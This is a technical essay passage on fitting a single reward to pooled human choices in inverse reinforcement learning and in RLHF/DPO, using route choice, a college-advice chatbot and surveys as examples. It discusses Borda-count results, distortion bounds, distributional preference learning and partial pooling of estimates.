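Machine learning has no comparison on real behavior as detailed as these. The work on Google Maps judged its reward by the quality of the recommended routes, and Kim and colleagues judged theirs by how well it predicted walkers' and drivers' actions. Researchers did check the reward itself in simulations, where pooling demonstrators sometimes distorted the entire reward, as in the pendulum task.

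Part of the difference probably comes from what each model contains. Keane's model has a loyalty score, which can absorb most of the persistence that lasting tastes produce. A reward that doesn't depend on past choices has no such term, so the same differences between people must be attributed to the weights on other features or to noise. Kim and colleagues' model can also attribute them to foresight, which it lets vary with the situation. They know which participant took each action, so they could refit their model with two or three rewards and see whether the estimates of foresight change, as Keane's estimate of loyalty did.

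### Records without names

Many machine learning datasets contain separate state-action pairs or short clips, with no record of who produced them. Keane's results show what is lost without that record. He compared each model's predictions with actual counts of what people bought after different earlier purchases. The table gives his chi-squared statistics, which sum the squared errors, each divided by the predicted count, so lower is better.

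| Earlier purchases taken into account | Same tastes, with loyalty | Varied tastes, no loyalty | Varied tastes and loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last one | 682 | 181 | 170 |
| The last two, both the same product | 1,545 | 246 | 199 |
| The last three, all the same product | 4,886 | 723 | 248 |

If the file had held only pairs of consecutive purchases, without identifying which pairs came from the same person, Keane could have calculated only the first row, and the models with and without loyalty would have looked about equally good. Telling them apart clearly requires runs of three purchases by the same person.

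The single-type model looks worse even in the first row, but only because Keane's version is fairly rigid. An analyst with only pairs of purchases could fit that row perfectly by giving everyone the same reward, with a separate bonus for each combination of last product and next product. She would then have no evidence against the assumption that all consumers are alike, because adding types could not improve the fit.

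Clips that contain several decisions are better than pairs because an analyst can fit a mixture to them and find that some show hurried driving and others careful driving. But she can't tell whether two clips came from one driver on different days. If she treats the two kinds of clip as two kinds of driver, she may be describing two moods that everybody has, in which case a forecast of how many people would pay for a faster road would be wrong.

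Long records also help only if enough people have them. The method that cancels out tastes needs at least four purchases per consumer. In Keane's sample of 1,150 consumers, only 550 made that many, and 244 made just one.

A random number can link each person's records without a name, although a long history can sometimes still reveal who someone is. When people choose from a short menu, the owner of the data could avoid that risk by publishing only how many people made each sequence of four choices. Aguirregabiria and Carro's estimates of the average effect need only those counts. Counts wouldn't work for driving, where almost every sequence of states is unique, so researchers would need the linked records.

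## Pooled preference judgments in language-model training

Developers of language models also fit rewards to choices without using a record of who made each choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit one reward function to judgments from many raters and train the model to write answers that score well.

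### From comparisons to a reward

The survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sets out the standard method. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

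This is the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 1$ and a menu of two. The reward $r$ is usually a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The developer adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, then trains the language model's policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

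The second term keeps the policy close to the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, partly so that it doesn't learn to exploit errors in the reward.

Since $r$ does not take the rater as an input, all raters share the same reward function. The likelihood has the same pooled form as in the first section, with comparisons in place of demonstrations, and when raters have different preferences, the fitted reward again converges to a pseudo-true reward.

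But the two kinds of data can produce quite different rewards. When drivers chose freely among three routes, the pooled fit ranked the middle route M last, although it was the best on average. Suppose the same drivers compare the routes two at a time. M beats A in 54% of comparisons, the same share of trips it took when route B was closed. M also beats B in 54% of comparisons, and A and B tie. The pooled reward now ranks M first, 0.18 units above the others. The rankings can differ this way because a route that is often the second choice can win many pairwise comparisons even though people rarely pick it from the full menu.

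### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a reward fitted to judgments pooled across hidden contexts ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others.

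The theorem assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data, and lets the reward take any value for each option. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of judgments that prefer $a$ to $c$. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c)$$

Now add one half to each side, as if $a$ had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $S(r(a))$, where

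$$S(x) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(x - r(c)\big)$$

and the sum covers every option. $S$ is therefore the same function whichever option we started from, and it always increases with $x$. So $r(a)$ is greater than $r(b)$ exactly when $a$ has the higher total of win shares, which is the Borda count apart from scale. The proof doesn't depend on how the raters make their choices, so it covers any mixture of them.

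The proof still works if the developer draws both answers independently from an uneven distribution, but each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it appears. The proof fails if some answers face mostly strong opponents and others mostly weak ones, because $S$ is then no longer the same for every option. A neural network also can't set each answer's reward separately, so the theorem describes real reward models only approximately.

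### Information that most raters don't need

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. The company that runs it asks users which answers they prefer, and most of these users come from high-income families. Some answers include information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college.

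Suppose this information costs 80% of raters one unit, because it wastes their time, and gives the other 20% a gain of ten. Its average value is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the answer with the information wins 20% of comparisons. Its pooled reward is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ units lower than that of the answer without the information, so a chatbot trained on that reward would learn to leave the information out.

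Noise in the raters' choices helps a little. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, the answer with the information wins

$$0.8\,\sigma(-1) + 0.2\,\sigma(10) \approx 41.5\%$$

of comparisons, because high-income raters care only slightly and often pick it anyway. Its fitted reward is then 0.34 units below the alternative. If the information cost them half a unit instead of one, it would win just over half the comparisons. But making the grant more valuable to low-income students would hardly matter, since they already choose the answer almost every time. Raising their gain from 10 units to 1,000 would increase its share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

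If raters scored each answer numerically, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average of +1.2. But this requires everyone to use the same scale, and a rater who wanted more influence could exaggerate their scores.

### When the majority prefers the better answer

The pooled reward can also be wrong when the majority is right about every pair. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from A. Answer C has a value of 2 for everyone.

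| Answer | Average value | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and A is worth more than twice as much as B on average, but the pooled reward ranks B first because B nearly always beats C. If the raters had never seen C, A would have ranked first. (The Borda counts include a tie of each answer with itself.)

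Raters can exploit this. Suppose the 60% who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's count falls to 0.40, C's rises to 0.53, and A wins with 0.57. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). The method relies on the fact that the policy that maximizes the objective above satisfies

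$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

The developer substitutes the right side of the equation for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself to fit the judgments. The model's probabilities then imply a reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with unlimited data from raters who have different preferences, this implied reward also follows the Borda count.

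They illustrate the consequences with three equal groups who judge summaries.

| Summary | Group that wants detail | Group that wants brevity | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO favors it. In each comparison, two groups prefer the medium summary by one unit and the third prefers the alternative by three. Under the softmax rule, a three-unit preference counts for only about twice as much as a one-unit preference, so the two mild preferences together narrowly outweigh the strong one. Comparisons also ranked the middle option first in the drivers' case, but that option was the best on average.

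The result can also depend on how often the developer samples each answer. In another of their examples, two groups of equal size give three answers the rewards (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4), so the second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second answer highest. At 4%, it ranks the first answer highest. More judgments would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

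To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each possible response, used a softmax model to generate comparisons between responses, and calculated Borda counts under different ways of sampling the responses. Changing the sampling could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top response for 136.

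### Helpful and harmless judgments in one file

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on a dataset that Anthropic released for training chatbots. Raters compared pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful and honest answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which instruction the rater was given.

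At first the models could guess the instruction from the prompt, since the harmlessness half was mostly attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. Given the same instruction as the original rater, GPT-3.5 agreed with her 63% of the time.

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and variance $s^2(a)$, and models the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ as

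$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s^2(a)+s^2(b)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed reward levels. To measure hidden context, they calculated the share of the total variation in reward that the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s^2(a)]}$$

With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With fixed levels, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the added hidden context, but an analyst who had only the combined data would find $r^2$ harder to interpret, because a value of 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data, which had a single set of instructions, in the other.

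The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores matched raters' choice of the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt.

| Training data | How the model scores an answer | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
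|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal distribution, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Fixed levels, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modeling the distribution reduced jailbreaks only when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalizes answers that look good under one instruction and terrible under the other. When they used the mean instead, the jailbreak rate was higher than with an ordinary reward model.

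That kind of caution suits harmful answers but not the grant information, which a cautious score would tend to rank even lower because raters disagree sharply about it. The normal version's mean doesn't solve the problem either, because in a choice between two answers it is always higher for the one that wins more than half the comparisons.

The experiment is good evidence that merging two sets of instructions makes a reward model more vulnerable than training on harmlessness alone does. It is weaker evidence about raters who disagree with each other, because the researchers created the conflict and a language model supplied half of the labels. They also tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

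### How far average utility can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly a pooled reward can serve its raters in the worst case. They give each rater her own utilities, between 0 and 1, and assume she chooses by the softmax rule with rationality parameter $\beta$. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method delivers half the average utility that was possible.

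Some distortion is unavoidable if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose a share $s$ of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at a small amount $\varepsilon$. Choose $s$ so that the special answer wins exactly half its comparisons:

$$s\,\big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big) = (1-s)\,\big(\tfrac12 - \sigma(-\beta\varepsilon)\big) \approx (1-s)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}$$

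The special answer has an average utility of $s$ and the others have $(1-s)\varepsilon$. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{s}{(1-s)\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{\beta}{4\,(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12)} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Every comparison in the data is a tie, so any method can find the special answer only by luck, and with many answers it will almost always choose one of the others. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number if it can choose any answer.

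| $\beta$ | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for the Borda count lies between the two columns, and is at least roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

A large ratio can come with a small loss. With $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the special answer has an average utility of 0.025 and the others have 0.010, so every answer is nearly worthless. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the averages are 0.46 and 0.27, so the ratio falls to 1.7, but the loss is more than ten times as large.

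Keeping the trained model close to the original can make things much worse. Suppose again that $\beta = 5$, and that 3% of raters value answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0, while the other 97% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. Against C, B wins 3.6% of comparisons and A wins 3.2%. When raters compare A and B directly, 71% choose A. But if C is 150 times as common in the data as either of them, these direct comparisons are so rare that the pooled reward ranks B above A.

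This mistake would be harmless if the model could write C. But if the original model almost never writes C, and training must keep the new model close to the original, the choice is effectively between A and B. The pooled reward then selects B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Their example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from the original model's output, and they leave open how bad the problem can be when the two match.

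They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, never exceeds the unavoidable distortion. It looks for a policy that no allowed alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it doesn't fit a reward. These theorems all cover worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical group of raters loses.

### Why single judgments can't reveal types

If each rater makes one anonymous comparison, the data record only how often raters preferred each answer in a pair. The answer with the grant information won 41.5% of comparisons in the mixed population above, and it would win the same share if every rater disliked the information by 0.34 units. The information's average value is +1.2 in the mixed population and −0.34 in the uniform one, but no amount of such data can distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for raters who always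 pick what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice.

Rankings contain more information than pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank three answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. In a second population, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons in both populations, but everyone's second choice is A in the first and B in the second. A single ranking from each rater would reveal the difference.

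According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argued for richer feedback because choices between two answers are not always enough to separate groups of raters. Raheja and Pochhi wrote that rankings of at least three answers are necessary, but that is too strong if the developer can link several comparisons by the same rater. For example, if the developer asks each rater in the mixed population about the grant information twice, about 26% will choose it both times, compared with 17% if everyone were alike.

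Shirali and colleagues use linked judgments like these to estimate how much rewards vary between raters and then approximately correct DPO. With many comparisons from one person, an analyst can also estimate that person's own reward. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 comparisons from each of several simulated users to infer how much each user cared about a fixed list of qualities, then built a personal model for each user. Depending on the task, the users preferred these models to one that weighted the qualities equally in 64 to 92% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

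Even a developer who doesn't know how much raters care can recover the average reward if every type judges every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be the amount by which type $u$ prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and look only at the pairs on which all the types agree. The odds that they agree on $y_2$ are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

so the log-odds give the sum of the types' reward differences. Take a panel of four high-income students and one low-income student. When they are unanimous, the odds in favor of the grant information are $e^{-4+10}$, or about 403 to 1, which correctly implies an average of $6/5 = 1.2$. But they are unanimous on only about one comparison in 190, and then only because all four high-income students have chosen against their own preference. If people made fewer mistakes than the softmax rule assumes, the estimate would be wrong.

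Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of rater, any training loss of this direct kind that is guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They tested the unanimity method on real chatbot conversations with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

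Raters can disagree without having different preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when raters have to choose, an even split may mean that they have opposite tastes or that they see no difference between the options. Letting them abstain or asking the same question again can help distinguish these cases. In other tasks, raters may be trying to estimate the same fact. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, give the example of couriers judging the difficulty of delivery routes. They attribute the couriers' disagreements to differing expertise and prove that accounting for it gives more precise estimates. This method would suit the college chatbot poorly because it could treat low-income students as unreliable.

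None of these studies measured how much average utility real raters lose when a developer pools their judgments. Measuring that loss would require a common scale for how strongly each rater cares, which comparisons alone don't provide.

### The case for the Borda count

The Borda count is a respectable voting rule, and some of the objections above also apply to the alternatives. In a choice between two answers, any rule that follows the majority would also reject the grant information. Maximizing average reward would include it, but only if a unit of reward means the same thing for every rater. Maximizing the average would also let a small group with extreme preferences override everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

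The Borda count also has the advantage of needing only pairwise shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is true of essentially no other scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives an answer points for each place it takes in a rater's ranking. For example, the two populations with different second choices have identical pairwise shares, so a rule based on those shares must treat them alike. A scoring rule can do that only if second place earns exactly halfway between the points for first and third.

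A stronger objection is that nobody chose this rule. Developers could have used others with the same data. The Copeland rule, for instance, ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority of comparisons, and it would have put A first in the example where the pooled reward chose B. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank language models from users' comparisons with a method that lets the analyst choose between Borda scores, Bradley–Terry scores and other kinds, because no rule is best by every standard.

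Voters in an election can also see and dispute the list of candidates. In language-model training, the candidates are whatever answers the developer happened to sample. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, increasing one answer's share from 2% to 4% changed the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* counts the sampled answers and the raters' instructions as part of the ballot's design. A developer who wants to defend the Borda count therefore also has to defend how she sampled the answers.

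## When one reward for everyone is good enough

Pooling people's judgments about language models at least follows an accepted voting rule, the Borda count. Pooling demonstrations can instead be defended when people want nearly the same thing, because one reward may then serve them almost as well as separate rewards would, and the analyst needs far fewer choices from each person to estimate it.

### Teachers who nearly agree

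Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, make this defense precise. They assume that there is an underlying reward with weights $w^*$, and that teacher $i$ acts optimally for her own weights,

$$w_i = w^* + \eta_i$$

where $\eta_i$ is a random perturbation, drawn independently for each teacher. The learner should do well by $w^*$. For moral choices, they support this assumption with an analogy by John Rawls. Speakers of a language share its grammar but make slips when they are tired or distracted, and people may similarly share moral rules that they follow imperfectly.

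Like Beliaev and Pedarsani's pooled learner, a policy that matches the teachers' average features earns as much under $w^*$ as the average teacher. The only error comes from having a limited number of trajectories of limited length. If there are $d$ features, each between −1 and 1, and $w^*$ has length at most 1, the error stays below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ when the number of teachers is at least

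$$n = \frac{72\, d\, \ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}$$

With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 27 million teachers, each observed for at least 66 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues expect large datasets to be available, and mention a system built on ethical judgments from 1.3 million people. With 1.3 million teachers, the guarantee would be only that the error is at most 0.45.

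The guarantee is loose because it allows for the worst possible variation between trajectories. Total rewards in this example can be as high as 32. If their standard deviation across trajectories were 3, only about 3,500 teachers would be needed for an error of 0.1, by ordinary sampling theory. In simulations on two gridworlds, 50 teachers were enough for the learned policy to earn almost exactly what the average teacher earned.

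This part of the result holds whatever the teachers want. Like-mindedness matters because it makes the average teacher good. Let $\mu^*$ be the feature expectations of the best policy for $w^*$, and $\mu_i$ those of teacher $i$. Her policy is the best for her own weights, so $w_i \cdot (\mu^* - \mu_i) \le 0$. Substituting $w^* + \eta_i$ for $w_i$ gives

$$w^* \cdot (\mu^* - \mu_i) \;\le\; \eta_i \cdot (\mu_i - \mu^*)$$

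The left side is her loss measured by the underlying reward, and it must be small if her perturbation is small. In the example with 10 features, normal perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight limit the average loss to about 2 units. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 20 units, which is too high to be useful.

Noothigattu and colleagues exclude teachers with "wildly divergent" rewards, because a policy that combined them might not be coherent. The drivers who want to save only time or only fuel are an example, since their weights of (3, 0) and (0, 3) are as far from the average as the average is from zero. The guarantee also covers only the policy in the environment where the teachers acted, not the fitted reward, which could still undervalue a new bypass.

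### Can another method beat the average teacher?

Noothigattu and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can do better than the average teacher in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their construction uses three actions, which could be three routes with the features (0.5, 0.5) for A, (1, −0.45) for B and (−0.45, 1) for C. If the underlying weights are (1, 1), A is worth 1 and the others 0.55 each. When each driver's weights vary around these values with normal noise of standard deviation 1, many drivers care so much more about one feature than the other that they prefer B or C, and each route is the favorite of a third of all drivers.

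Drivers' favorite routes earn an average of 0.70 under the underlying reward, 30% less than A. Because the three routes are equally popular, a pooled softmax fit returns weights of (0, 0). Its policy therefore also earns 0.70, as guaranteed, but the fitted reward contains no information about which route is best.

To show that no other method could find the best route, they add two features and rotate the routes' roles so that B is the compromise on the new pair. The best route is A if the underlying weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) and B if the weights are (0, 0, 1, 1). They claim that each route is still the favorite of a third of drivers in both cases, so no method can tell from the data which case is true.

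That claim holds if drivers differ only on the two features that the underlying reward uses. But the model perturbs every weight, including those that are zero in the underlying reward. With normal perturbations of all four weights, about 41% of drivers favor A in the first case and 24% in the second, so an analyst could easily tell the cases apart.

In fact, if normal perturbations affect every weight, the shares always reveal the best option. Consider the average value of a driver's favorite,

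$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\, (w+\eta)\cdot\phi(a)\Big]$$

The gradient of $F$ is the average features of the favorites, so two underlying rewards that produce the same shares also produce the same gradient. $F$ is convex, and with normal perturbations its gradient can be the same at two points only if moving from one to the other changes every option's value by the same amount, so the two rewards rank the options identically. The impossibility theorem is therefore too strong as stated. It must either restrict how teachers differ or assume that the analyst doesn't know the distribution of their differences, as is usual in practice.

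Noothigattu and colleagues give a method that beats the average teacher when each teacher makes a single choice. It assumes normal perturbations and looks for the underlying weights that best predict how many teachers favor each option. In simulations with 500 teachers and three options, it nearly always found the best option, even in some cases where hardly any teacher favored it and picking the most popular option failed. The method fits one underlying reward, but it also models the differences between teachers.

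### Few choices per person

A pooled estimate can be useful even when people clearly differ, because separate estimates from short records are noisy. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many cents each driver would pay to save a minute. Each trip gives a noisy measurement with variance $s$, and the true values vary between drivers with variance $t$. If each of $N$ drivers makes $n$ trips, the expected squared errors for any one driver are

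$$\text{separate: } \frac{s}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } t\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) + \frac{s}{nN}$$

The pooled estimate is better exactly when $t < s/n$. Pooling introduces a bias, because a driver's true value differs from the average, but it nearly eliminates the sampling noise. The number of drivers doesn't affect which estimate is better, but more trips per driver favor separate estimates.

Partial pooling is the middle course. The analyst moves each driver's own average, $\bar y_i$, part of the way toward the overall average, $\bar y$:

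$$\hat\theta_i = B\,\bar y_i + (1-B)\,\bar y, \qquad B = \frac{t}{t + s/n}$$

$B$ is close to 1 when drivers differ a lot or have long records, so each driver mostly keeps her own estimate, and close to 0 when they are similar or have short records. With many drivers, the expected squared error is $t(s/n)/(t+s/n)$, which is smaller than both $t$ and $s/n$. The analyst can estimate $s$ from the variation within each driver's record, then subtract $s/n$ from the variance of the drivers' averages, which is $t + s/n$, to estimate $t$.

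Suppose the standard deviation is 20 cents for single measurements and 5 cents for drivers' true values. The typical errors, in cents, are then as follows.

| Trips per driver | Separate | Pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Mixed logit works in a similar way when economists use it to estimate individual tastes. So does the pendulum experiment method that gave demonstrators a shared goal and penalized large personal style rewards.

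The rule needs a correction for inverse reinforcement learning, because a pooled softmax fit does not converge to the average of people's weights. If it misses the average by $b$, its squared error is about $t + b^2$. For example, suppose drivers choose among the earlier routes A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and M (0.6, 0.6). If half of them have weights $(1.5+x,\, 1.5-x)$ and the other half have $(1.5-x,\, 1.5+x)$, the average is (1.5, 1.5) for any $x$.

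| $x$ | Variance between drivers, $t$ | Pooled weight | Squared error of pooled weight | Trips per driver for separate fits to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.09 | about 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.61 | about 200 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | −2.8 | 20.6 | about 14 |

(The last column uses the standard large-sample formula, so it is rough, especially for 14 trips.)

When disagreement is small, $b$ is roughly proportional to $t$, so $b^2$ shrinks much faster than $t$. Doubling $x$ from 0.25 to 0.5 roughly quadruples the miss, from 0.15 to 0.60. Pooling is therefore a very good choice for the drivers in the first row. Separate fits need so many trips because M is nearly halfway between A and B, so one driver's choices give little information about her total weight on time and fuel. In the last row, pooling still beats separate fits to a handful of trips, but only because both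 are useless. A typical error of 4.5 is larger than any of the true weights.

### One goal, different circumstances

Two demonstrators who share a reward can reveal more about it when they have different horizons or face different environments, as long as the analyst knows who did what.

Suppose one driver ignores the future and values driving past a cheap filling station 1 unit more than stopping there. A second driver has the same reward and a discount factor of 0.9, and she values stopping 0.8 units more than driving past. The difference of 1.8 must come from the future, so she values having a full tank at her next decision $1.8/0.9 = 2$ units more than having a nearly empty one. We could not infer this from either driver's choices alone.

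Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a test that an analyst can run before fitting anything. With one softmax expert, each state has one unknown number, the value of being there. With two experts, each state has two unknowns, but the experts' rewards must agree for every state and action. A grid with 100 states and four actions therefore gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 199, one less than the number of unknowns. In their grid, two experts who faced different amounts of randomness passed the test, as did two with different discount factors.

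The test always fails if the state includes something that evolves by itself, such as the weather. A bonus for every rainy day wouldn't change anyone's choices, so we can't tell whether the reward contains one, however many experts we observe. This doesn't always matter for prediction. In a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover the reward, but data from four experts who faced different winds were enough to train an optimal policy for new wind conditions.

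Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors for the experts, there may be no reward that reproduces their behavior, or only one reward may do so, and it may not be the true one. But with more than two experts, they found that usually only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the data can reveal the discount factors as well as the reward.

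Less skilled demonstrators can help too. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the analyst observes one optimal expert and knows a limit on how far each of the others falls short of the optimum. If the optimal driver takes road A, the analyst learns only that A is at least as good as B. If another driver takes B and falls short by at most 0.2 units, then A can't be better by more than 0.2. A weaker driver adds information only if she acts differently from the best one, and she adds the most when she falls short by little. The analyst needs more data to use the weaker drivers, especially if they act randomly.

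*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal expert. The method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator loses no more than her stated limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. In one test, simulated travelers crossed a grid with 20 portals. The table shows how much the truly best policy would lose under the fitted reward, so zero is ideal.

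| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Stated limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Pooled maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Stated limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Pooled maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

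In the last two rows, the travelers all want the same thing and together they know every portal, but the pooled fit hardly improves. Most travelers walk past any given portal, so the fitted reward favors walking past it. Merging their behavior is therefore the wrong way to find the single reward they share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs limits that analysts may not know in practice.

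Inferring a reward from limits on each demonstrator's loss works only if the demonstrators share that reward. Suppose one driver always takes road A and another always takes road B, because each prefers her road by 3 units. An analyst who assumes that they share a reward and that each loses at most 0.1 will conclude that the roads differ by no more than 0.1. The limit on losses is correct, since each driver is optimal by her own reward, but the conclusion is far from the 3-unit difference that each driver sees between the roads.

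### What it costs to look for types

Models with several types can introduce errors that a pooled fit avoids, for example when the types reflect a condition missing from the data rather than differences between people. Suppose all drivers are alike and take the fast road on 90% of trips in ordinary weeks and 50% in icy ones. The data cover ten trips by each driver within a single week, and that week was icy for half the drivers. A mixture model with no variable for ice will find two types of driver and fit much better than a single reward. But if next week is equally likely to be icy or ordinary, every driver will take the fast road with probability 70%. The pooled fit predicts this exactly, while the mixture is wrong by about 20 percentage points for most drivers.

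The analyst can also assume the wrong distribution of tastes. Suppose half the drivers prefer the fast road by 3 units and half prefer the slow road by 3, and the estimate from each driver's record has a variance of 9. Separate and pooled estimates both have a squared error of 9. Partial pooling with the formula above, which is ideal for normally distributed tastes, reduces the error to 4.5. An analyst who knew about the two groups could reduce it to about 4.1, so assuming the wrong distribution adds only about 0.4 here.

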